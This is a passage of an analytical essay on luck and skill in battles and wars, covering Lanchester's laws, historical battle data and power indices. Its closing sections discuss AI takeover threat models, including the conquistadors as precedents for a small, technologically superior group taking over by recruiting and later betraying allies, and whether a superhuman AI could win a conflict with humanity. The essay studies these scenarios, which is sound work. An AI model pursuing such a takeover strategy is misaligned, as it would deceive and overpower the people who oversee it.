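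Language models could play thousands of games, as Payne suggests, which would give much better estimates of their win rates. But if the rules exaggerate the value of a missile or reward reckless threats, every game will contain the same mistake, and playing more games won't average it out.

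## Battles: numbers, quality and chance

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to calculate the course of a battle from only the number and quality of the soldiers. His equations leave out the luck involved in real battles, so in them the stronger side always wins.

### The square law

Suppose two armies shoot at each other, and every soldier can see and aim at the enemy. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side. Let a and b be their quality, meaning how many enemies each soldier puts out of action per unit of time. Each side's losses are then proportional to the other side's numbers:

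dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short route from here to the winner. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

The constant can't change sign, so the side with the larger value of quality times numbers squared must win. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of equal quality to the finish, the constant is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. When the smaller army has nobody left, the larger one has √360,000 = 600 survivors, so it has lost only 400 soldiers.

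Because the law squares numbers but not quality, an army half the size of its opponent needs four times the quality to match it, and loses if it has only three times the quality.

A good commander can overcome a numerical disadvantage by choosing when and where to fight. Suppose the army of 800 catches the army of 1,000 split in half and fights the halves one after the other. It has about 624 soldiers left after the first fight, or √(800² − 500²), and about 374 after the second. The smaller army wins without any change in its soldiers or weapons.

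The square law also depends on aimed fire. If gunners fire blindly into an area, or soldiers fight hand to hand, numbers matter less and a linear law applies, in which aA − bB stays constant. The army of 1,000 then has only 200 survivors, and an army half the size of its opponent needs only twice the quality to fight it evenly.

Few armies fight to the last soldier, so their willingness to accept losses also affects who wins. Under the square law, an attacker with three times the numbers is evenly matched with a defender nine times as effective per soldier if both give up after the same percentage of losses. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, also consider an attacker who gives up after losing 30% and a defender who holds out until 50%. That defender needs to be only about six times as effective per soldier to match the attacker.

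### Luck among individual soldiers

The simplest way to add luck is to make each casualty random. *Theory of Combat* (Brown, 1963) and *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare* (Kingman, 2002) both analyse such battles. In the random version of the square law, the next casualty is on side B with probability aA / (aA + bB).

If two soldiers fight one of equal quality, the first casualty is the lone soldier two times in three, and the pair wins. Otherwise one soldier is left on each side, with even chances. The pair therefore wins 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Brown's method calculates the odds for larger armies in the same way, one casualty at a time.

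Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, give an approximation for large battles. If M soldiers fight N of equal quality, the first side wins with probability Φ(θ), where

θ = ½(M² − N²) / √[(M³ + N³)/3]

If both armies become 100 times as large, the top of this fraction becomes 10,000 times as large and the bottom 1,000 times, so θ becomes 10 times as large. θ therefore grows with the square root of army size, just as the better side's advantage grows with the square root of the number of rounds in a long match.

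| Larger army | Smaller army | Larger army wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 79% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 800 | Almost always |
| 1,000 | 980 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 99.3% |

If this were the only kind of luck in war, differences in strength would make battles between large armies highly predictable. Losses are also permanent in the model, so a lead tends to grow. When two equal armies of 1,000 fight until one is wiped out, the winner pulls ahead by luck and ends with about 187 survivors on average.

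### What happened in real battles

Real battles are much less predictable. The Dupuy Institute's *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database* compares force ratios, counted in soldiers, with results in two sets of battles. One has 672 engagements between 1904 and 1991, mostly from the Second World War and fought by divisions, which usually have more than 10,000 soldiers. The other has 243 battles between 1600 and 1900. The table leaves out the few attacks in which the attacker had less than half as many soldiers as the defender, and its force-ratio bands are approximate.

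| Force ratio | Attackers won, 1904–1991 | Engagements | Attackers won, 1600–1900 | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 | 54% | 81 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 | 56% | 71 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 | 63% | 38 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 | 50% | 16 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 | 57% | 7 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 | 100% | 5 |
| 3.50–3.99 | 77% | 30 | 0% | 2 |
| 4.00–5.99 | 65% | 66 | 75% | 4 |
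| 6.00–7.99 | 88% | 17 | – | – |
| About 8 or more | 100% | 22 | 67% | 6 |

Under the random square law, a division with a 1.25-to-1 advantage in numbers would almost certainly beat an equally good one. In real battles, attackers at about that ratio won 55% of the time. In the older battles, attackers' win rate barely changed with relative numbers. Outnumbered attackers won 54% of the time, and those with at least twice the defender's numbers won 60%.

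Tullock's contest success function doesn't fit well either. For an attacker who wins a share p of battles at a force ratio r, its exponent must be

m = ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln r

Calculated from the middle of each band in the newer data, m is about 0.9 at ratios of 1.00–1.49, 1.6 at 2.50–2.99 and 0.4 at 4.06–5.87. A single curve would need the same m throughout. The lowest value also fits badly with the results at the largest ratios. If m were 0.4, an attacker with 13 times the defender's numbers would win only 74% of the time, and the chance of 22 wins in a row would be about one in 800.

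Part of the dip at high ratios comes from attacks that weren't serious attempts to win, as some large forces sent only a battalion forward to probe the defence. When the Dupuy Institute removed 102 engagements with limited attacks or little action, the success rate at ratios of 4.06–5.87 rose from 65% to 73%. But the success rate at 1.00–1.49 also rose, to 62%, so the three values of m became 2.2, 1.6 and 0.6.

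In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) estimated m at 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 engagements in the Second World War. At these values, a side with a two-to-one advantage would win 62% of the time in the first period and 91% in the second. However, Hwang counted soldiers for the earlier battles and used a ratio of "combat power", which also reflects weapons, for the later ones. The higher estimate may come from a better measure of strength as well as a change in warfare.

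Whether numbers predict the outcome of a battle can depend heavily on what a study counts. In *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, Schwartz (1990) analysed 260 battles between 1937 and 1982 and found that the ratio of tanks significantly predicted whether an attack succeeded, but the ratio of troops did not.

Lanchester's equations also predict casualties poorly. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, fitted them to 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Another analyst, Daniel Willard, had earlier fitted them to battles between 1618 and 1905. Taken literally, both sets of results mean that soldiers become deadlier as their own side shrinks. MacKay points out that the equations assume constant fighting without tactics, while most well-recorded battles are a series of smaller engagements. He also reports a fit to many battles that implies raising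 numbers to the power of 0.7, not 2.

### The three-to-one rule

A popular rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. The US Army uses a version of this rule for planning, and a 2014 manual gives the defender a better than even chance at that ratio. The data contradict that estimate if the ratio refers to troop numbers. Attackers won 69% of the modern engagements in which they had 3.00 to 3.49 times the defender's numbers, and 9 of the 12 battles in the older set at ratios between 2.5 and 3.5.

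The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* argues that the rule makes more sense as a starting point for planning. A commander might begin by placing one battalion against an enemy regiment, then reinforce it, give it artillery support or pull it back as the battle develops, so the battalion need not fight the whole battle at the initial three-to-one ratio.

The figures also don't rule out a version of the rule, cited by Liang and Zhong, that requires a 3-to-1 advantage on each main line of attack, not across the whole battlefield. Suppose 9,000 defenders are spread evenly over three sectors and 13,500 soldiers attack. The attacker can leave 2,250 soldiers opposite each of two sectors and send 9,000 against the 3,000 defenders in the third. The attacker then has a 3-to-1 advantage where it hopes to break through, even though the overall ratio is only 1.5-to-1.

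In the 1980s, analysts used the rule to judge whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack in Europe. The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* describes a long dispute over it between John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein. Mearsheimer relied on the rule, Epstein cited Trevor Dupuy's battle data against it, and Mearsheimer then questioned the data.

### Shocks that hit a whole army

Large battles stay uncertain partly because some chance events can affect a whole army at once, such as bad weather, a surprise attack or a commander's mistake. Unlike the luck of individual soldiers, these events don't average out in a larger army, just as firing more missiles doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how often they hit.

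Suppose 800 soldiers fight 1,000 of normally equal quality, but in one battle out of four a shock doubles the smaller army's quality relative to the larger one's. The smaller army's strength under the square law is then 2 × 800², or 1,280,000, compared with 1,000,000, and it wins. The larger army wins the other three, so its chance of winning is 75%, and it would still be 75% if 80,000 soldiers fought 100,000.

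In Liang and Zhong's model, the random part of each side's losses grows in proportion to the size of the armies, so the attacker's chance of winning doesn't depend on how many soldiers fight, provided the force ratio stays the same. Their derivation is doubtful because it gives each soldier the casualty rate of the whole army. But shocks that affect many soldiers at once would also make random losses grow in proportion to army size.

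The usual size of such shocks is hard to measure. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, found that surprise, leadership and morale all helped determine who won. In Schwartz's data, attackers who achieved surprise succeeded only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than those who didn't, depending on how well the defender had prepared. Only 34 of the attacks compared involved surprise, so the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. Commanders may also rely on surprise when they lack other advantages, which would make it look less useful than it is.

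### How commanders' choices hide the effect of numbers

Commanders tend to attack when they expect to win, which also makes numbers look less important than they are. Suppose every commander could judge the odds perfectly and attacked as soon as the chance of success reached 60%. A commander with excellent troops might attack while outnumbered, and one with poor troops might wait for a three-to-one advantage. Attackers would then win 60% of battles at every force ratio, even though extra soldiers would have improved any one commander's chances.

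The resulting figures can be misleading, as they are for the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 to 1973. The Dupuy Institute's data include 17 attacks by outnumbered forces, of which 13 succeeded. Of the 11 attacks at ratios between about 3-to-1 and 6-to-1, only 3 succeeded. Outnumbered attackers did better because Israel, whose forces were much more capable, made 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks. The one by an Arab army failed.

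The same problem affects other advantages. Schwartz found that terrain had no significant effect on success, and suggests that attackers probably avoided bad ground unless something else favoured them.

The effect of numbers is clearer when the armies are similar. In the American Civil War, most senior officers on both sides had trained at the same academy, and their soldiers used similar weapons. In the Dupuy Institute's data, outnumbered attackers won only 2 of 14 battles, while attackers who outnumbered the defenders by at least two to one won 6 of 9.

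The curve was also steep in the 116 engagements from 1944 that the Dupuy Institute compared with the Avalon Hill table. These were fought between German forces and the Western Allies, and the institute considers the two sides roughly equal in competence. Attackers won 79% of engagements at ratios of about 1.2 to 1.9, 90% at 1.95 to 2.56, and all 42 at 2.71 or more. The first two figures imply an m of about 3, far above the 0.9 at the low ratios in the full data set. Differences in quality, which a count of soldiers misses, therefore probably cause much of the apparent randomness in the full set. Allied air power and artillery, which the count also misses, may explain some of the steepness.

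### German and Soviet attacks in 1943

To isolate quality, a researcher can compare attacks by two armies against each other at similar force ratios. The Dupuy Institute did this with 73 engagements from the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943:

| Force ratio | German attacks that failed | Soviet attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly even or lower | 20% of 5 | 70% of 10 |
| About 1.2 to 1.9 | 6% of 17 | 50% of 11 |
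| About 1.9 or more | 0% of 21 | 44% of 9 |

German attacks at about 2-to-1 or better never failed, while 4 of the 9 Soviet attacks at such ratios did. If both armies had been equally likely to fail, the chance of all four failures being Soviet would have been less than 0.5%. The Germans may have had larger advantages, since the highest Soviet ratio was 2.89 and the German band has no stated upper limit. But the gap in failure rates was just as wide in the middle band, where the two armies' ratios were similar.

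The Dupuy Institute concludes that German divisions were two or three times as good as Soviet ones. Under the square law, even three times the quality would make up for only a 1.7-to-1 disadvantage in numbers, so Soviet attacks at 1.9-to-1 or better should have succeeded every time. Under the linear law, the same quality would make up for a three-to-one disadvantage, which is closer to what happened. This test is rough because it leaves out the advantage defenders get from prepared positions.

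Quality here includes weapons, training and communications as well as the commanders' decisions, so a difference in quality isn't the same as a skill gap. The Dupuy Institute also calculated the figure from the results of the fighting, so it isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted them.

An army that fights less effectively than its opponent can still win more often if it brings enough soldiers and equipment. In Schwartz's data, Soviet attacks on German forces succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 67% for German attacks on Soviet forces. These rates don't hold the force ratio constant.

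### Can good tactics outweigh numbers?

In *Military Power* (2004), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many soldiers it has or how advanced their weapons are. By 1914, firepower had become so deadly that troops in the open could not survive for long. Armies responded with what Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out and move from cover to cover while other troops fire to keep the enemy from firing back. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves behind them.

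Biddle's evidence includes three detailed case studies. In March 1918, German infantry using these methods broke through British lines after years in which most attacks on the Western Front had gained little ground. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with a large advantage in tanks and aircraft but failed to break through a deep German defence. In 1991, American-led forces destroyed poorly prepared Iraqi positions with very few losses. Biddle attributes the low losses to Iraqi mistakes combined with advanced American weapons, not to the weapons alone.

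Lanchester's equations suggest one reason such methods could work. MacKay points out that tanks firing from hidden, widely spaced positions can still aim, while the enemy has to fire blindly. The hidden side's losses then depend less on how many enemies it faces.

But numbers also matter. Rotte and Schmidt found that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period they studied, from 1600 to 1973. Good tactics can make each soldier more effective and still leave the side with more soldiers a large advantage, as the 42 successful attacks out of 42 in 1944 suggest. It is also hard to judge in advance how well an army will fight. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that Biddle himself says predictions based on how armies use their forces have a poor record.

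The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought that even the most talented commander in modern Europe would find it very hard to beat an army twice as large. He could name only two clear exceptions, Frederick the Great's victories at Rossbach and Leuthen. The Dupuy Institute's data for 1600 to 1900 include 13 battles in which the attacker had less than half the defender's numbers, and the attacker won 7 of them. Those battles were not all in Europe, and the attackers probably had advantages that made them willing to fight at such odds. The results show that an army can overcome a two-to-one disadvantage, but not how often an average commander would succeed.

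## Wars: how well measured power predicts the winner

A war usually contains many battles, and if the luck in each were independent, the stronger side would win wars more reliably than battles. But Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that, of all human activities, war was "the most like a gambling game". Commanders know their own situation but have only uncertain reports of the enemy's, and accidents upset large plans as well as small ones.

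The comparison with poker is imperfect because poker players must use whatever cards they are dealt, while governments spend years choosing, equipping and training their forces. Much of the uncertainty in war also comes from an enemy who is trying to deceive, rather than from a random deal. Better forces therefore give a country an advantage before the fighting starts. But a government may fight only one war that matters, so its advantage has less chance to show than a poker professional's edge does over thousands of hands.

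Clausewitz called the small difficulties that accumulate in war "friction". *‘Shadows of Uncertainty’* (2010), an article on his treatment of chance, cites the comparison with moving under water, where a movement that is easy on land becomes very difficult. An army is made up of people, any of whom may be late, lost or mistaken. If a plan needs 20 units to arrive on time and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, they will all be on time only 36% of the time. Raising each unit's chance to 99% raises that figure to 82%.

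Training and experience reduce friction, so it is partly luck and partly skill. The same article cites the analyst Barry Watts's view that the difference in friction between the two sides is what counts.

### The capability ratio

To test how far strength decides wars, researchers most often measure it with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, the index combines a country's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. The capability ratio is one country's score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) gives Russia a score of 0.11 at the time of its 1904–1905 war with Japan, more than double Japan's. Russia lost the war even though these scores put its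 capability ratio above two-thirds.

The ratio predicts outcomes poorly in general, not just in this case. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested it on militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars, and found it "barely better than random guessing." They then used machine learning to build a new score, Dispute Outcome Expectations, from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better.

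The capability ratio loses information because it fixes the weight of each component in advance. A country with 10% of the world's total population and urban population but 1% of each of the other four components would have an average share of 4%. A country with 1% of both population totals and 5.5% of each of the other four would also average 4%, so the ratio treats a war between them as even. Carroll and Kenkel's method uses the six components as separate predictors and estimates from past disputes how they combine.

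"Ten times better" refers to the improvement in log loss, not to how often the forecasts are right. Log loss is a standard way to score a probability forecast. It is a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens, while a 90% forecast receives 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. A model's improvement is the percentage by which it cuts the average penalty, compared with a forecaster who gives the same odds for every dispute.

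Suppose disputes have two equally common outcomes, and a model predicts each dispute with the same confidence and is right as often as that confidence implies. It must pick the winner 56% of the time to cut the penalty by 1%, and 68% of the time to cut it by 10%. Even with the 10% reduction, the model is wrong about almost a third of disputes. Real disputes are harder to score because many end with no winner.

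Carroll and Kenkel collected no new data about any country, so part of what had looked like chance was poor measurement. The remaining errors could come from luck or from factors the index leaves out, such as morale and leadership, and the comparison can't separate the two. Some of the new score's success may also come from patterns in who quarrels with whom, which would help it predict disputes without making it a better measure of military strength.

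The index was also designed for a different purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as a proxy that scholars used to explain how the major powers interact over time. Steinback and Childs object that it counts steel in an age of microprocessors and treats energy use as a sign of output, although the Soviet Union burned more energy to produce less. It also doesn't measure how much of a country's strength can reach the battlefield. In *War and Power*, O'Brien (2025) similarly disputes the idea that the size and military prowess of great powers decide wars.

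### Disputes that never become wars

Even a perfect measure of power could predict the winners of wars badly, because countries choose which wars to fight. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when a deal would usually leave both sides better off.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 to the stronger country (70 − 10) and 20 to the weaker one (30 − 10), so any division that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80 is better than war for both. According to Fearon, they might fight anyway mainly because each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, or because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts.

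If disagreement about the odds causes the war, the two sides' estimates of the stronger country's chance of winning must differ by more than 20 percentage points in this example, enough to outweigh the combined costs of war. Closely matched countries could easily disagree by that much, with one side estimating 65% and the other 40%. When the stronger side has a 95% chance and knows it, the weaker side would have to put that chance below 75%. In a more lopsided contest, the likely winner is more obvious, so the weaker side is more likely to give way.

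When a country gets what it wants by threatening a much weaker neighbour, its success doesn't appear in the records of wars. The wars that are recorded should therefore include an unusual number of close contests and misjudged ones. The data on battles had the same problem, because commanders tended to attack when they expected to win.

Many crises end without fighting. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, reports that about 70% of grave crises and about 37% of lesser ones turn into conflict. In the rest, the countries settle the dispute or drop it.

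It is harder to establish whether unequal countries fight less often. *The Balance of Power and War* analyses pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and finds that more unequal pairs are less likely to fight. It also finds that the stronger country in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation. The chapter presents these results as contradictory, but they could both be true if unequal pairs seldom fight and the stronger side starts most of the fights they do have.

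Both effects are tiny. In the second analysis, doubling a country's power relative to another's raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6%, while being neighbours multiplies those odds by about 23. This only weakly supports the idea that lopsided disputes are usually settled peacefully. It doesn't refute Fearon's argument, which depends on what each side believes and already has, as well as on its power.

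Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their new score and found a pattern closer to Fearon's logic. Conflict was always most likely when the country with the fewest benefits had most of the power. A country that would probably win a war but holds little of what is in dispute has the most to gain by demanding a new division, and its opponent has the most to give up.

### Will and the choice of how to fight

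The weaker side may also care more about the result. Clausewitz described a country's power of resistance as the product of its available means and the strength of its will. A great power with 100 units of resources that commits a fifth of them to a distant war is using 20. An opponent with 30 units that is fighting for survival may commit all 30. Under Tullock's formula with m at 2, the side with fewer total resources then wins 69% of the time. Judged by total resources, its win would be an upset, but it was the favourite because it committed more.

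In his 2001 article *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted such upsets in conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other, judged by population and armed forces. The weaker side won almost 30% of these conflicts. If the advantage were exactly ten to one, that rate would imply an m of about 0.4 in Tullock's formula, and a side with twice its opponent's power would win only 57% of the time.

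The weak side's win rate also rose in each half-century, from 12% in 1800–1849 to 21%, 35% and then 55% after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes this to how the two sides' strategies match up. A direct strategy, such as a conventional attack or defence, targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, targets the enemy's will to continue. The weak side won only 24% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but 63% when they used opposite kinds. A guerrilla army that refuses open battle avoids the kind of fight in which the strong side's advantage counts most, and a long war gives the strong side's public time to lose patience.

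The Taliban's war against the United States from 2001 to 2021 fits this explanation. According to Steinback and Childs, the Taliban survived because the United States, which had other strategic concerns, could not destroy them inside Pakistan. They later returned and overthrew the Afghan government.

Arreguín-Toft's figures depend heavily on how a researcher codes each war. Many wars don't fit a single pair of strategies. In Vietnam, the communist side used guerrillas for years but also launched large conventional offensives, and it took Saigon in 1975 with tanks and regular troops after American forces had left. The researcher usually knows who won, and may look harder for a mismatch of strategies when the strong side lost. The totals also depend on how the researcher counts stalemates. The rise in weak-side wins over time has other possible causes, since many nineteenth-century conflicts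 were colonial conquests, while after 1950 weak sides could often get weapons from a rival superpower.

The difference between 24% and 63% is so large that some of it is probably real despite these problems. But it doesn't show that a weak side can raise its chances to 63% just by turning to guerrilla warfare. Success also requires somewhere to hide, support from the population and a willingness to accept years of suffering, and sides with these advantages are the most likely to choose guerrilla warfare.

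### Long wars and sudden collapse

A side can lose battles and still win a war if it has time to recover. Say that the stronger side wins 60% of battles and that the war ends when one side has won k more battles than the other. The odds in the stronger side's favour are then (0.6/0.4)^k to 1:

| Lead needed to win the war | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 battle | 60% |
| 3 battles | 77% |
| 5 battles | 88% |

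Rome lost a huge army to Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BC, raised new ones and won the war 15 years later. The Soviet Union lost millions of soldiers in 1941 and took Berlin in 1945. Both had reserves of people and territory that one defeat could not destroy. Clausewitz argues that war never consists of a single blow, partly because a country can't use its whole territory and population, or all its allies, at the same moment. The slower a war goes, the easier it is to repair a mistake, and even a country that loses the war may regard the result as temporary.

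In 1940, France had no time to replace a bad plan that affected its entire campaign. The Allied armies together were about as large as Germany's, but the main German attack came through the Ardennes, where the French had few good troops, and cut off the best Allied forces in the north. France signed an armistice six weeks after the offensive began.

How long a war lasts also determines which measures of power matter. Population and steel production matter if a country has years to turn them into armies. In a short war, the forces ready at the start matter much more than the size of the economy behind them. Steinback and Childs point out that fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008 lasted less than two weeks, and that the American-led coalition defeated Iraq's armed forces in 2003 in little more than a month. They consider long wars between states to be the exception, including the one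 in Ukraine.

Moving first appears to help a country substantially in minor disputes but very little in wars. This finding comes from *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015), which applies a Bradley–Terry model, from the same family as Elo's formula, to conflicts between countries. We would expect this difference if the victim of a first strike usually has time to recover during a war, although the average may hide a few cases, like France, in which the first strike decided the war.

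### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Two sixteenth-century Spanish expeditions are among the most extreme apparent victories of the weak over the strong. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and within about a year the Spanish had captured and killed the emperor and occupied the capital.

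Local allies explain much of the result in Mexico. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan peacefully and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage, but in 1520 an uprising drove the Spanish out with heavy losses. They found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was an enemy of the Aztecs, and returned with a coalition. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, gives these estimates for the final assault:

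| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish soldiers | About 1,000 | None |
| Local warriors | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | None |

The Spanish made up about 1% of the attacking army. Estimates of the two armies' sizes vary so widely that the attackers could have outnumbered the defenders by more than two to one or been outnumbered by more than three to one. Either way, the coalition was a much stronger opponent than 500 Spaniards alone, even if some of its members held back.

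Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. It killed people on all sides, including the Aztec emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma, but the Spanish suffered much less because many had survived the disease in childhood. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir several years before Pizarro arrived. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when the Spanish appeared.

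Steel swords, armour and horses made each Spanish soldier far more dangerous in close combat. Their guns were few and slow to fire, and probably mattered less. At Cajamarca, Pizarro invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his escort of several thousand mostly unarmed people and captured him. An army of tens of thousands was camped nearby but did not intervene.

Experience made the ambush possible. The Spanish had spent decades conquering Caribbean islands, and Pizarro knew that Cortés had gained control by seizing a ruler. Atahualpa had apparently heard nothing of events in Mexico and had no reason to expect such an attack from so small a group. Like the ring attack on KataGo, the method worked against a much stronger opponent that had never faced it. The Incas adapted and in 1536 besieged the Spanish in Cusco for months, but by then Pizarro's side had reinforcements and many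 local allies.

Kokotajlo used the conquests to challenge the idea that a group must be more powerful than everyone else combined before it can take over. A small group with somewhat better technology and strategy could divide its opponents, recruit some of them and later betray them, as the Spanish did when they broke treaties with their allies. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given later that year, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed this overall opinion.

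The historian Matthew Restall had already rejected the idea that a handful of exceptional men defeated empires in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He puts more weight on disease and divisions among the native peoples, and treats steel weapons as a further advantage. The Tlaxcalans were fighting an old enemy for their own reasons, so calling the war a victory by 500 men leaves out most of the winning side. Conquest also took much longer than the famous dates suggest, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

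Restall's account weakens the claim that a tiny group can overpower a vastly stronger society by itself. It weakens the claim about recruiting allies less, because the Spanish still ruled the people who had done most of the fighting afterward. Disease is a bigger problem for the precedent. Its defenders reply that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured important Indian Ocean ports in the same period without help from epidemics. But holding a chain of ports is a much smaller achievement than conquering the Aztec or Inca empire, so the comparison can't show that disease was unnecessary in the Americas.

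Both expeditions also needed luck. Cortés nearly lost everything in 1520, and Pizarro arrived just as a civil war was ending. Other Spanish expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four of them are known to have reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto led about 600 people through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539, but he conquered no territory and died during the expedition.

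Anyone who studies only Cortés and Pizarro will therefore overestimate the chances of a typical expedition. If ten expeditions each had a 20% chance of success, at least two would succeed 62% of the time. The risks were also unequal, because Spain lost a few hundred people in a failed expedition and could send another, while an empire that lost its capital and its ruler might never recover. An empire that faced ten such expeditions in a row would have only an 11% chance of surviving them all.

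## Conflict involving AI systems: chess-like or poker-like?

People commanded both sides in every past war, which limited the skill gap between them. A future conflict could be between people and an AI system that plans much better than any of them, or between two AI systems of nearly equal ability. In the noise model, the size of the skill gap matters as much as the amount of luck. Two people could therefore agree about how chaotic a conflict would be but disagree about who would win, because they have different expectations of how capable AI will become.

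### The chess analogy

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask the reader to imagine playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. The reader can confidently predict that Carlsen will win but can't predict his moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as he does. If one of his moves looks like a mistake, the reader should assume they have missed something.

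Yudkowsky and Soares call one agent efficient relative to another if the second can't predict any of the ways the first falls short. They compare this with share prices. Tomorrow's price will probably differ from today's, but most people can't tell whether it will be higher or lower. A plan to outwit a much more intelligent AI has the same problem, because the AI can probably think of anything its opponents can.

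They add that this takes a very large skill gap. An opponent who is only moderately better usually wins, but some of their apparent blunders are real. The argument therefore applies to AI far beyond human ability, and much less to an AI that is slightly ahead.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles saw no point in working out the details of such a fight because the amateur can't expect to win.

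Some of titotal's readers thought that chess understates the danger. One pointed out that no amount of intelligence can beat a careful opponent at tic-tac-toe because the game offers so few moves, and argued that skill can make more difference in chess and vastly more in the real world. Another replied that real-world actions have very uncertain effects, so greater intelligence might help only on average over a long time, and not in a single struggle for power.

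Both readers could be right. A wider choice of actions allows a larger skill gap because there are more good moves to overlook, but it doesn't remove the luck. Stratego players can choose among an enormous number of arrangements, and they still have to guess their opponent's.

An AI might also win a fight for control of the future while failing at some tasks that people find easy. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through Black's defence. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the rules end the game in a draw. Even so, Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the highest any person has achieved.

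A blind spot matters much more if an opponent can create the situation that exposes it. Blocked positions like this one are rare, and according to one commenter, fixing the problem hasn't improved Stockfish's overall strength enough to justify the extra complexity. KataGo's weakness with rings was serious because an attacker could create a ring in almost every game. People fighting an AI would need a weakness of that kind, and probably a copy of the AI to practise on. A developer has copies of its own models, but the victim of an attack by someone else's AI usually has no copy of that AI.

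### Limits on planning

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued instead that superior reasoning becomes less useful as plans get longer, because small uncertainties grow and large numbers of people react unpredictably.

Weather forecasts show how this can happen. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and starts at 1% of the level that would make the forecast useless. The forecast is useful for about a week. Making the first measurements 1,000 times as accurate adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.

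Barak and Edelman therefore expected AI to make a bigger difference as an engineer than as a chief executive. They imagined a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and doubted the second would have much of an advantage. As evidence, they cited Swedish army test scores. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. If fast reasoning were the key to leadership, they would have expected leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

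The same scores also suggest that reasoning helps. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the figure rose to 0.6 for medium-sized companies and 0.85 for the largest. The comparison covers only the range of human ability, so it can't show the effect of thinking a hundred times faster than a rival.

Chaos limits control less than it limits prediction. A driver can't predict the traffic an hour ahead but still reaches the right address by reacting to it. A plan can also avoid relying on a forecast. A reader of a similar essay by Erik Hoel pointed out that nobody needs to predict next week's weather if the plan works in any weather.

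Hoel's essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that many problems have no better solution for a superior intelligence to find. A perfect chess player with only a king and pawns will lose to an ordinary opponent who has every piece. Hoel thought that great StarCraft players could probably beat a superintelligence consistently if it started even 30 seconds late, and compared a lone AI trying to conquer the world to a player with one worker on a map full of enemy bases.

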